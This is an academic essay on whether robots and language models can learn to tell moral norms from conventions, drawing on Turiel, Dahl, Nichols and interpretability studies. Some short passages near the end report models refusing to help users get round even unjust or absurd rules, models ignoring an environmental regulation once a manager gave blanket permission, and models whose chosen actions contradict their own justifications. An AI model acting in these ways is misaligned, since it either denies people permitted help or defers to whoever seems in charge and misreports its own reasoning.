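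In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) identifies three weaknesses of axioms like these: they ignore an agent's purpose, they require people to list their moral intuitions in advance, and the machine can't criticise them. Olson instead proposes a logic based on Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. A maxim has the form "I will do this act for this purpose." To test one, we imagine a world where everyone with that purpose does the same act, and ask whether the act would still achieve it. If everyone who needed money made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe such promises and they would no longer get anyone money, so making one is impermissible. By the same test, a robot shouldn't cut in line to save time, because if everyone in a hurry went to the front, doing so wouldn't save any.

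The surgeon passes this test, since cutting willing patients to save their lives would still work if every surgeon did it. The logic can also prove a duty to help. Suppose someone resolves never to help others so as to have more leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure, so in the imagined world nobody would help anybody. But everyone needs help at some time to stay alive, and a dead person can't pursue leisure. The resolution therefore contradicts itself, and the person must sometimes help someone. But this duty is imperfect, and it doesn't tell the robot to help the injured man in front of it.

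The test may also be too lenient about consent. Cutting an *unwilling* patient to save his life would presumably still work if every surgeon did it, so the test seems to permit that too, unless the description of the act includes the refusal. Olson recognises a related problem with descriptions in general. Murder might pass the test if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but leaves out what matters. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, so someone would have to make sure the robot describes a shove as pushing a patient and not as clearing the corridor.

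## Learning which norms are moral from evidence

By the age of four, most children treat hitting differently from wearing pyjamas to school, though nobody has given them a list of moral axioms. If a robot could learn the difference as they do, its designer would not have to decide which norms are moral. The robot could draw on several signals, though each can also mislead it: what an act does to people, how others correct the person who does it, what reasons they give, whether other places have the same rule, and what happens when someone in charge lifts the rule.

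### What happens to the victim

Turiel thought that children work out moral rules largely by themselves. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, a child at nursery school wants a swing that another child is using, so he pushes the other child off and hits him. A girl who sees this doesn't need anyone to tell her that it is wrong. According to Turiel, she can reason roughly as follows:

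1. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, which she knows is undesirable.
2. She considers why the offender did it and whether his reason was good enough.
3. She imagines the same scene without the attack and compares the two outcomes.
4. She prefers the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, and concludes that people ought not to hit each other.

The teacher plays no part in this reasoning, which may be why the girl would say that a teacher's permission makes no difference. Turiel doesn't explain how she gets to that answer.

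A robot that copied this method would need to recognise distress, trace it to a particular act, and estimate what would have happened otherwise. These are difficult engineering problems, but the girl's last step is harder still. She goes from a description, "that hurt him", to a rule, "people ought not to do that", which doesn't follow logically from it. She must be relying on another premise or a different kind of inference. As the encyclopedia points out, Turiel doesn't say what that premise or inference is, or where she got it. He also doesn't say how she knows which motives are good enough.

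A designer could supply the premise by programming the robot to count suffering against an act unless there is a good reason for it. But this premise is itself a moral axiom, even if it replaces a longer list of them. People may have a similar built-in premise. Royzman, Leeman and Baron suggested in 2009 that evolution gave humans something like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a prohibition on harming people that holds even when another person orders the harm. On their view, children learn rules from others but automatically give special status to rules about other people's welfare.

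Even with this premise, pain is an unreliable guide to which norms are moral. A robot that couldn't judge motives would classify painful injections as wrong. It would also miss wrongs that cause no visible distress, such as reading a sleeping patient's notes. A visitor whom nobody greets may also look upset, although her distress depends on local custom.

*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) describes an experiment in which Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether children use consequences to tell moral rules from conventions. They showed preschoolers an unfamiliar action, which an adult then prohibited. Children who had seen the action hurt a puppet regarded it as a moral transgression, while those who had seen it make a box produce a sound regarded it as a breach of convention or as nothing wrong. Since an adult prohibited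 the action in both cases, the puppet's pain seems to have caused the difference. But for the same reason, the experiment can't show that children would have inferred a prohibition from the pain alone, as Turiel believed.

### How people correct an act

Dahl doubts that children learn what is wrong from consequences alone. A toddler who bites his sister doesn't feel the pain himself, as he would if he fell off a couch, so he depends more on other people to show him that biting is wrong.

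To find out what they show him, Dahl's team filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours when the youngest child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. Mothers stepped in 120 times because the child was hurting a person or pet, 699 times because he was doing something dangerous to himself, and 1,042 times because he was causing inconvenience, for example by spilling food. They were more insistent about harm to others:

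| What the mother did | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a direct command, such as "Don't hit your brother" (share of all commands) | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Used physical force, such as holding the child back (share of interventions) | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Tried to distract the child (share of situations) | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Comforted the child or otherwise softened the message (share of situations in which the child was upset) | 8% | 41% | 51% |

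The amount of harm does not fully explain the mothers' reactions. On a scale from 1 to 5, coders rated the potential injuries at 2.94 when the child endangered himself and 2.05 when he hurt someone else. The infants complied immediately more often when they had hurt someone (59%) than when they had caused inconvenience (46%), so they may already have distinguished the two.

A robot could measure some of this with a microphone and a parser that distinguishes "Stop that" from "Shall we stop that?" But most of the orders people give aren't about moral matters. Dahl's percentages imply that mothers gave at least one direct command in about 1,350 situations, and that the child was hurting someone in only 7% of them. A robot that treated every direct command as a sign of a moral norm would be wrong in the other 93%.

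Dahl also left out breaches of convention, which made up just 2% of the situations. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) compared such breaches directly with moral transgressions, reporting preliminary results on 98 incidents at four preschools, 48 moral and 50 conventional. Observers rated how intensely adults responded, and the averages were almost identical, at 1.42 for moral transgressions and 1.45 for conventional ones. One teacher, furious that a boy had drawn on something with a crayon, told him he would be scrubbing it off after school.

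The two studies don't contradict each other, because refusing to back down is different from sounding angry, and Dahl's comparison was with danger and inconvenience. But a designer who wants to separate moral norms from conventions has little reason to rely on how forceful a correction is.

Knowing who responds is more useful. In Nucci and Turiel's study, another child responded to 82.5% of the moral transgressions, and that child was almost always the victim. Only adults responded to 46 of the 50 breaches of convention, and in three of the other four cases the child who responded was copying an adult. On a ward, a complaint from the person affected by an act would therefore be better evidence of a moral norm than a complaint from staff. The robot would have to work out who was affected, and it would learn nothing from a victim who was sedated or afraid to complain.

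### The reasons people give

The mothers in Dahl's study gave a reason in 41% of situations. When they explained why the child shouldn't hurt someone, they mentioned the harm to the other person 63% of the time, as in "That'll hurt your sister." When they gave a reason in situations involving inconvenience, it was of this kind only about 1% of the time.

These figures suggest that a reason mentioning harm to others is much stronger evidence of harm than a direct command. Mothers dealt with inconvenience about nine times as often as with harm to others, so before hearing anything, a learner should put the odds that a correction concerns harm rather than inconvenience at roughly 1 to 9. A command is 1.2 times as likely to be direct when the child has hurt someone as when the child has caused inconvenience, so hearing a direct command raises the odds only to about 1 to 7. A reason that mentions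 harm to others is about 63 times as likely when the child has hurt someone, so hearing one raises the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of harm.

The comparison somewhat overstates how informative reasons are. Dahl's team classified unclear incidents by phoning the mothers to ask what had concerned them, and counted an incident as an inconvenience only if it involved no harm. The mothers' explanations were therefore likely to match the categories. But Dahl notes that earlier observations by Judith Smetana, which did include breaches of convention, also found that caregivers explained moral transgressions differently, by referring to other people's welfare.

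To use reasons, a robot has to separate them from the rest of what people say. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, give the example of a cleaning robot that picks up a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

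One system for Baxter, a two-armed robot, can learn general rules from examples or take them directly from instructions. It can also use a rule to infer facts. If Baxter has a rule against throwing away people's belongings, and someone stops it from throwing away an object that may or may not have an owner, the system uses Bayes' rule to raise its estimate of the probability that the object belongs to somebody.

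Baxter's rules contain part of the speaker's reason, since each one forbids an action based on conditions such as the object's owner, colour or location. But a ban that protects Casey's property has the same format as a ban on touching anything in a certain area. Pepper and the norm-frame system described earlier also learn what a norm requires without learning whether it is moral. Olson and Forbus's later system does separate moral norms from non-moral ones, but only by using axioms its designers wrote. A designer could add a slot for the kind of norm to any of these systems and fill it according to people's reasons.

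That slot would often be empty or wrong. Staff give many orders without explaining them. They may also cite the handbook for a rule that protects patients, or invent a safety reason for one that only keeps the ward tidy. Some people have no reason that fits their judgement. In a 1991 study by Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb, many American students said that incest would be wrong whatever a country's laws or customs were, but they justified this by appealing to custom or to what is natural, and seldom mentioned harm or rights. A robot that relied on their reasons would classify the rule as a convention, even though their answers about laws and customs would mark it as moral.

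### Where people agree

Agreement is another kind of evidence about whether a rule holds everywhere or only for a particular group. May (2023), *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month. She may at first think this is true everywhere, but then she sees films in which people treat July as summer. One good explanation is that both sides are right about their own hemisphere. Nichols thinks children learn about rules in a similar way. If people disagree about whether cousins may marry, the rule is probably relative to a group, but if nearly everyone condemns stealing, the rule against it probably holds everywhere.

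Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report several experiments in which people used consensus to infer whether a claim was universally true. According to a summary in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, by Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, people who hear that the vast majority agree about a moral issue are more likely to consider the answer universal than people who hear of a bare majority. Ayars and Nichols also found that people who reject universalism still regard highly unusual positions as mistaken, much as someone who knows that seasons vary would still correct a person who called July spring when everyone else called it summer or winter.

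The following calculation illustrates how a robot could make such an inference. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the robot has information from six hospitals about whether each has a certain rule, and considers two hypotheses equally likely at the start:

- **Universal:** the rule holds everywhere, but hospitals sometimes get it wrong, so each has the rule with probability 0.95.
- **Relative:** each hospital decides for itself, and has the rule with probability 0.5.

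If all six hospitals forbid pushing, the probability of this evidence is 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735 on the universal hypothesis and 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016 on the relative one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rule is universal is 0.735 / (0.735 + 0.016), or about 98%. The same method gives these results for other rules:

| Rule | Hospitals that have it | Probability that it is universal |
|---|---|---|
| Don't push people | 6 of 6 | 98% |
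| Robots wear a blue cover | 3 of 6 | 0.7% |
| Keep right in corridors | 6 of 6 | 98% |
| Don't restrain a patient without a doctor's order | 4 of 6 | 12% |

The robot gets the first two rules right but would probably misclassify the others. If every hospital it knows of keeps right, it can't tell that keeping right is a convention, as with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule about restraint protects patients' rights, but hospitals disagree about it, so the robot would treat it like the rule about the colour of its cover. People seem to make a similar inference about contested moral issues. Sytsma and colleagues report that Americans tend to regard the wrongness of bank robbery as universal, but not the answers to questions about abortion or euthanasia. Agreement is therefore evidence about how widely a rule applies, which is only part of what makes it moral.

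The calculation also assumes that the hospitals decided independently. If all six belong to one company and copied the same handbook, the robot has only one piece of evidence, and the probability for the pushing rule drops from 98% to 66%. People often overlook this kind of copying. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (*The Illusion of Consensus*, 2019) found that participants evaluated consensus superficially and failed to distinguish true consensus from false. A robot could do better by recording where each hospital got its rule.

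A robot should also be careful when people say that something is wrong everywhere. Moss (2025) presents evidence that such claims signal how tolerant the speaker is of disagreement. A nurse who says that a practice is "just wrong, full stop" may be telling her colleagues not to argue with her, and may know nothing about other hospitals.

Nichols's theory also predicts how far a learner will extend a rule beyond the examples it has seen. May gives the example of a friend who picks a die at random from a set with six to ten sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting less than 6. Each result has a probability of 1/6 on a six-sided die and 1/10 on a ten-sided one, so the 12 rolls together favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1. This illustrates the size principle, by which the narrowest hypothesis that fits the evidence gains the most support. In *Rational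 Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use this principle to explain some of the distinctions people draw between moral rules.

For example, children who only hear that they shouldn't steal from members of their own community can reasonably infer that the rule doesn't protect outsiders. A robot that had heard a dozen warnings against pushing patients, and none against pushing porters, might likewise infer that it may push porters. To prevent such mistakes, its teachers would need to mention other kinds of people and other places. The principle applies only if the examples could have come from the wider group. A robot that has never left the ward could only have received its corrections there, so it can't infer from their location whether the rule holds elsewhere.

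### When someone lifts the rule

If a supervisor cancels the duty to greet visitors and nobody complains when the staff stop greeting them, the robot has good evidence that greeting is a convention. To use this evidence, the robot would have to record each time a rule is cancelled and compare how people react to the same act before and after.

Supervisors rarely waive the rules that matter most, and a robot can't ask for permission to push people and then try it. It could instead observe how often staff give way over smaller breaches. In Dahl's study, mothers compromised or relented in 10.3% of situations involving inconvenience, but in only 2.5% of those involving harm to others. Dahl suggests that such experiences may lead children to see rules about inconvenience as negotiable.

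The difference is clear over hundreds of cases, but a robot would need to see many corrections to use it for a single rule. Each correction in which nobody gives way is about 1.09 times (0.975 / 0.897) as likely if the rule concerns harm as if it concerns inconvenience. If the corrections are independent, it takes 28 of them in a row to multiply the odds that the rule concerns harm by ten. On a well-run ward, it might take years for the robot to see 28 people corrected for pushing.

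The robot can ask the nurses what they would think if the supervisor allowed the act, which is the authority question from Turiel's interview. This is much faster than waiting for a real waiver. The robot should also give their answers more weight than their silence after a real waiver, because staff who think a new policy is wrong may keep quiet to protect their jobs.

### If the community is callous

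Suppose staff on a ward routinely handle confused patients roughly. Nobody corrects anyone for it or gives reasons against it, and the staff all agree it is acceptable and say it is up to the supervisor. A robot that learned from these signals would conclude that no moral norm forbids it. May makes a similar objection to Nichols's theory, which relies mainly on what parents or society consider a violation. The theory may explain how children learn the rules around them, but it isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics.

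Relying on consensus could make the problem worse. Sytsma and colleagues note that when 75% of people hold one view on a scientific question, we tend to think the other 25% are mistaken, but we would attribute a similar split over a piece of music to taste. A robot that treats rough handling as having one right answer therefore has a reason to discount a lone objector, as does a robot that weights its teachers by how often they agree. Sytsma and colleagues also simulated populations of 1,000 agents, some of whom treated a question as having a single right answer and adopted any view that at least 70% of the agents they had sampled seemed to hold. When all the agents started out this way, they quickly converged on one belief unless they began almost evenly divided. Further simulations showed that this tendency helps people coordinate but can also entrench inequality.

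The best reply to the objection is that the staff don't control all the evidence. If a porter drags a confused man out of his chair, the man cries out whether or not anyone on the ward minds. As Olson argues, no sensor can detect wrongness, but a camera and microphone can pick up signs of pain, and those signs don't depend on what the staff think of the act that caused the pain.

This gives the robot a way to notice that its teachers may be wrong, if it already counts the man's pain as a reason against the act. It can't learn to count his pain from staff who ignore it. The staff could also corrupt the evidence if they helped train the robot's pain detector and labelled his cries as "agitation". Patients who have found that complaining doesn't help may also stop crying out.

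May describes another way people come to reject what their community taught them. Many Americans changed their minds about homosexuality after someone they loved came out as gay, because they could not consistently respect that person's relationship and condemn others like it. A robot could look for similar inconsistencies. If staff drag a confused patient out of a chair but would never do this to a lucid patient who showed the same signs of pain, the robot could ask them what justifies the difference. There may be a good reason, such as a fire. If there isn't, the robot should refuse to copy the practice and report it to someone outside the ward.

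## Whether language models separate moral norms from conventions

A large language model learns norms from text that people wrote for other purposes, without anyone labeling which norms are moral. Designers increasingly use these models to direct robots, so it matters whether patterns in text are enough for a model to learn the difference between moral norms and conventions. The models can usually identify which kind of norm is involved, but there is little evidence that the kind of norm has much effect on their verdicts, and even less evidence about what they would do if a supervisor waived a rule.

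Early systems put manners and morals into one format. For Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, crowd workers wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb, each judging an act, some as minor as running a blender at five in the morning. The dataset labeled ethics and social norms separately, but Delphi, a 2021 system from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained only to give verdicts. Its training data contained 1.7 million judgments, some of them from Social Chemistry, and it answered any description of an act with a phrase such as "It's rude" or "It's wrong". Both answers counted as "bad", and neither indicated whether permission would make the act acceptable.

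General-purpose models now give moral and conventional verdicts without a special dataset and can explain them at length. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine whether different components produce the two kinds of verdict.

### What the "moral" parts of a model respond to

If a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong", a component that pushed it towards this answer might respond to moral content, to any judgment of someone's conduct, or only to the word "morally". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini tested these explanations on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

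The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differed by a word or so, with one phrase better than the other by a single standard. For example, a moral pair contrasted comforting a crying child with mocking one, and an etiquette pair contrasted greeting the host of a party with avoiding them. Other pairs concerned prudence, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. A last group described better and worse things, such as harvests, rather than anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which they mostly agreed: 80 moral, 107 involving other norms (22 of them etiquette) and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

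The researchers gave the models each phrase with and without "morally" after it. They measured each verdict by subtracting the total probability of 14 disapproving next words, such as "wrong", from that of 14 approving ones, such as "acceptable".

They then looked for the attention heads behind the verdict. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words. The researchers ran the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how far the verdict moved. They repeated this for every head and divided each effect by the total for all heads, which gave each head a share of the effect. In each model they followed the ten heads that had looked most moral in an earlier search, which used different pairs. The three explanations predict different shares for these heads:

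| If the heads respond to | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger share for moral pairs than for other norms | Larger share for moral pairs than for other norms |
| Any judgment of conduct | Equal shares for moral pairs and other norms | Equal shares for moral pairs and other norms |
| The word "morally" | Similar shares for all pairs | No special role for any pairs |

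The ratio of the heads' share for moral pairs to their share for other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Even without the word, the heads' share was four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads. These results rule out the third explanation and make the first unlikely.

Disabling the heads had similar effects on moral pairs and other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the gap between the verdicts on better and worse phrases shrank by a median of 23% for moral pairs and 28% for other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, disabling the heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

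The heads' role is even wider than judging conduct. Without the word "morally", they had the same share for pairs that involve no norm, such as winning versus losing a raffle, as for pairs about norms. They seem to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad, at least where people are concerned.

These results depended on suitable controls. Liga and colleagues first compared moral pairs with neutral ones on topics such as the weather in Paris. In one small model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. On average, the effects were 2.25 times as large. When the comparison pairs involved other norms and had the same wording, the ratio fell to 1.03. Researchers who used only neutral controls could therefore report hundreds of "moral" heads whose effects are just as large for table manners.

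Wording also explained most of the results for features, which are patterns that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's internal state. The features that had seemed moral responded mainly to the word "morally". When "is morally" followed, descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word "morally", moral phrases activated them only 1% to 33% as strongly as they did with it.

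The models could still distinguish the norms. After giving them five example sentences, the researchers had the models complete "is a matter of" for each phrase. The models gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They could even distinguish norms on the same topic. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is mainly a moral failing, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. In 84% of these matched cases, the models gave moral words more probability for the version that endangered someone else.

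This information had a small effect on verdicts. The researchers removed or exchanged the part of the internal state associated with moral words in eight of the models. In seven of them, the change weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11% and affected other preferences less or not at all.

On the ward, a model like these would probably label greeting visitors as manners and not pushing people as morality, but its negative verdicts on breaches of both would come from mostly the same components. This overlap alone does not mean the model fails to draw Turiel's distinction. A nurse may also use one general capacity to judge rudeness and cruelty, yet accept that a supervisor can permit only the rudeness. The experiment did not vary permission, so it can't show whether the models' verdicts would change in the same way. The models were also fairly small, and they completed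 sentences instead of holding conversations or choosing actions. When they had to choose between two options labelled A and B, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

### Moral foundations and social norms

A language model can hold information about whether a norm is moral or conventional without having components that specialise in the distinction. It represents a text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If moral and conventional violations tend to lie in different parts of that space, there is a direction from one group to the other.

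Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used more than 200 short scenarios for each foundation and, as a control, 216 scenarios about social norms based on Turiel's theory. To find the direction for care, for example, they subtracted the average point for the social-norm scenarios from the average point for the care scenarios.

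They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far the posts lay along each direction. Seven of the 14 models were base models, which have learned only to predict text. In all seven, posts about every foundation were separate from the baseline posts, but by a modest 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Even in the base model with the clearest separation, a post about a foundation scored higher than a baseline post only about 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

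Base models already separate moral norms from conventions, so the separation must come from text statistics rather than later training on how to behave. Later training strengthened the separation for care in one Llama model but weakened it for all five moral foundations in a Qwen model of similar size.

Yu and colleagues also found that adding a moral foundation's direction to a model's internal state shifted its answers to a questionnaire about that foundation, in proportion to the amount added. This held in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The result is compatible with the finding that moral and other verdicts share the same heads, because a direction can carry information about a norm's kind even when the model's components handle every kind of norm.

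It is less clear whether these directions separate morality from convention. The control scenarios were breaches of social norms, but Yu and colleagues describe the baseline Reddit posts as "Social Norm" in some places and "non-moral" in others. If many of those posts concerned no norm at all, the test partly measured whether a model can recognize that a norm is involved. Moral foundations theory also counts respect for authority and tradition as moral, though Turiel would treat much of it as convention. Authority was the foundation most clearly separated from the baseline, so a model could do well on this test by drawing the line between morality and convention differently from Turiel.

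In one Llama model, fairness partly overlapped with the social-norm baseline, and in 12 of the 14 models it was closer to authority than to care. These results tentatively place fairness between harm and convention, as people's ratings do. If the overlap affects a model's behaviour, a robot using that model might treat the rule about waiting at the medicine counter as mere procedure rather than a matter of fairness.

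In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026), Reblitz-Richardson studied what the moral foundations have in common. For each of six foundations (the five above and liberty), a simple classifier learned to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, which gave a direction for that foundation. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In a small model, OLMo-2 1B, the average similarity between foundations was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six other concepts, including sentiment, tense and grammaticality. The foundations therefore share something that these other concepts lack, and it appears early in training. The average similarity rose from 0.06 before training to 0.31 after 2,000 of the first 36,000 training steps.

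However, none of the control concepts was another kind of norm, so the shared component might mark morality, any judgment of conduct, or just emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this last possibility open. Given the heads that served etiquette as well as morality, the component is at least as likely to mark any judgment of conduct as to mark morality specifically. Adding classifiers for etiquette and prudence would show whether their directions share the same component.

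### What models answer about rules

No published study seems to have tested current models with Turiel's authority and generality questions on a balanced set of moral and conventional rules. The Lunar New Year benchmark described earlier covers part of this, since it included reversed family customs, which the models readily accepted. A full test would also reverse rules against harm.

Explanations are not a good substitute for these questions, because a persuasive account of why an act is wrong doesn't settle whether someone in charge could permit it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 explain why ten moral or conventional transgressions were or were not wrong. Nearly 300 American adults compared its explanations with ones by university students, without knowing that an AI had written any of them.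 They preferred GPT-4's on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. But the researchers didn't ask GPT-4 whether someone in charge could permit the acts.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how far added context shifts models towards breaking a rule. When the context favoured breaking the rule because of the consequences, the average shift was 0.101 for "do not kill", 0.105 for "do not break the law" and 0.004 for "do not cheat". If models treated the law as something authorities can change and killing as wrong whatever authorities say, one might expect a larger difference between those two rules. This is weak evidence, though, because good consequences can sometimes justify breaking a moral rule, and none of the contexts included permission to break the rule.

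*User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing, especially when the user's stated role was something like judge or debt collector. This may be because killing can be self-defence, whereas "breaking the law" already describes a violation. Either way, a robot that used these ratings to identify moral norms would treat even a minor legal violation as more serious than killing.

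Models can also be too rigid. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), they refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. But in the purchasing experiment described earlier, many models ignored an environmental regulation once a manager had given blanket permission. Models may tend to defer to whoever seems to be in charge, regardless of a rule's purpose, which would explain both results. This is only a guess because the tasks were very different, but such deference would be a serious fault in a robot whose supervisor might waive the wrong rule.

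### EgoNormia's results by kind of norm

A robot has to recognise norms in what it sees as well as in text. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. For each question, the model chooses the best of five next actions, then the best justification. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model must weigh safety against the duty to help. The norms fall into seven categories: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication.

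The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right in 53.7% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. Nobody seems to have published scores for the newest models, which would probably do better.

Models did well on safety and coordination but struggled with communication, which here means making one's intentions clear to others. This pattern doesn't match the distinction between morality and convention, because safety norms are mostly about harm, while many coordination norms are conventions. The good results on safety are therefore not a sign that models have a special grasp of moral norms.

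More than 70% of the errors came from poor reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% from misreading the scene. In 100 tasks they examined more closely, Rezaei and colleagues found that mistakes about which norm should take precedence made up a larger share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors than of the weaker GPT-4o's. Knowing which norms are moral could help a model decide which takes precedence, for example when politeness conflicts with safety. The benchmark can't show whether a model uses such knowledge, because each task involves choosing the best action in one setting, and the local rules never change.

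### How tests of the distinction can mislead

Stories about hitting and wearing pyjamas to school have appeared in the psychological literature for decades, so a model has probably read both the questions and the usual answers. The transgressions that GPT-4 explained also came from published research. A tester should write new items, preferably about invented acts. For example, a hospital might forbid robots to "zib" a bed. In one version of the story, zibbing jolts the bed and hurts the patient, and in the other it changes the colour of a lamp. Memorising the classic stories would not by itself give a model any basis for answering that a supervisor could permit zibbing when it changes the lamp but not when it hurts the patient.

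Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on EgoNormia fell to 22.1% when it was given the questions and answer options without any video, below the 25.3% it could have got by always choosing the same option. The wording of the options therefore did not reveal the answers.

A model may also be able to tell moral norms from conventions by their wording alone. If moral language is itself a sanction, as Leibo and colleagues hold, people may use it to enforce a dress code as well as a ban on violence. A model that relied on such language would learn which rules people defend most forcefully. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) used new phrasings to test whether models respond only to familiar words when a moral question appeals to rules or to consequences. The difference between the two kinds of appeal had its own internal structure in three models, but Shi describes this as sensitivity to styles of moral reasoning,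 not as internalised normative reasoning. A tester can make wording a less useful cue by describing a shove neutrally, as "moving a patient aside and bruising his arm", and a missing blue cover as "a disgraceful violation".

A model may also state the distinction correctly but fail to apply it. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classified more than 600 responses by 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Nearly all the responses, regardless of model size, used the language of Kohlberg's highest stages, at which people appeal to principles beyond existing rules. Yet some models systematically chose actions that didn't fit their justifications. One way to look for such gaps is to ask a model whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether it would report, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does. The last answer is still only the model's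 prediction about itself.

For a robot, the better test is to put the model in control of a simulated ward, have the supervisor waive both the greeting rule and the rule against pushing, and record what it does. These invented figures show why the test needs both rules:

| What the robot has learned | Greets visitors after the waiver | Avoids pushing after the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Only some rules can be waived | 5% | 99% |
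| The supervisor can waive anything | 5% | 10% |
| No rule can be waived | 95% | 99% |

A tester has to waive both rules to tell the three robots apart, because waiving only the greeting rule would not distinguish the first robot from the second, and waiving only the rule against pushing would not distinguish the first from the third. The test also has to give the robot a reason to push, such as an urgent linen delivery and a visitor blocking the corridor. Without one, even a robot that lets the supervisor waive any rule might never push anybody.

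## Whether learned conformity amounts to moral competence

A robot could pass that test on the simulated ward even if it avoids pushing only because it predicts that people would condemn a shove. Whether such a robot is morally competent depends on what competence requires beyond conformity. Some researchers look for further abilities, such as explaining and apologising, or for an understanding of each norm's purpose. Some philosophers think that making a real moral judgement requires caring about the people affected.

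### What Malle and Scheutz require

Malle and Scheutz divide a robot's moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, and the abilities to judge, act and communicate morally. The norm system comes first because judgment, action and communication all depend on it. The robot uses the vocabulary mainly to communicate, which includes criticising other people's violations and explaining its own to justify them, apologise or promise to do better.

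A ward robot that only conforms to what it has learned has parts of this list:

| Element | Example on the ward | Does a merely conforming robot have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm system | Storing that pushing is forbidden and greeting expected | Yes, perhaps without the reasons |
| Moral vocabulary | Using "unfair", "careless" or "on purpose" correctly | Not necessarily |
| Moral judgement | Deciding how far a porter is to blame for knocking a patient over | No |
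| Moral action | Waiting instead of pushing past | Yes, in familiar situations |
| Moral communication | Telling a patient why it bumped his chair, and apologising | No |

Learned conformity falls furthest short of moral competence in judging other people's conduct. A conforming robot has to choose among its own options, but it never has to work out whether a porter who caused harm tripped, was careless or meant to do it. Staff would notice this shortcoming as soon as they asked the robot to report accidents.

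When Malle and Scheutz listed the components of moral competence, they thought that robots had rudimentary moral competence at best. Language models have since made two of those components, moral vocabulary and communication, much easier to build. A robot can now apologise fluently for bruising a patient without changing its planning, and then bruise the next patient in the same way. An apology is evidence of competence only if the robot's later conduct is consistent with it.

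A robot could also have all five elements on the list and still treat all norms alike. It might, for example, apologise in the same words for bruising someone and for forgetting to say "good morning".

### The spirit of a norm

Nurses knock before they enter a patient's room. A robot that had learned this by watching them would knock on a deaf patient's door and go straight in, although he would have no warning and might be undressing. The robot would have followed the norm exactly. A nurse who knows that people knock to protect privacy would find another way to announce herself, such as flicking the light switch.

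In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that purely data-driven methods are inadequate for robots that deal with people in real time. Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. They think a robot can learn the spirit of a norm only if it combines learning from data with common-sense inference.

The knocking example suggests why. As long as every patient can hear, "knock" and "warn the patient" lead to the same behaviour, so the robot cannot learn from any number of observations which rule the nurses are following. It would need to see what they do in cases where the two rules require different actions, with new examples for each kind of case.

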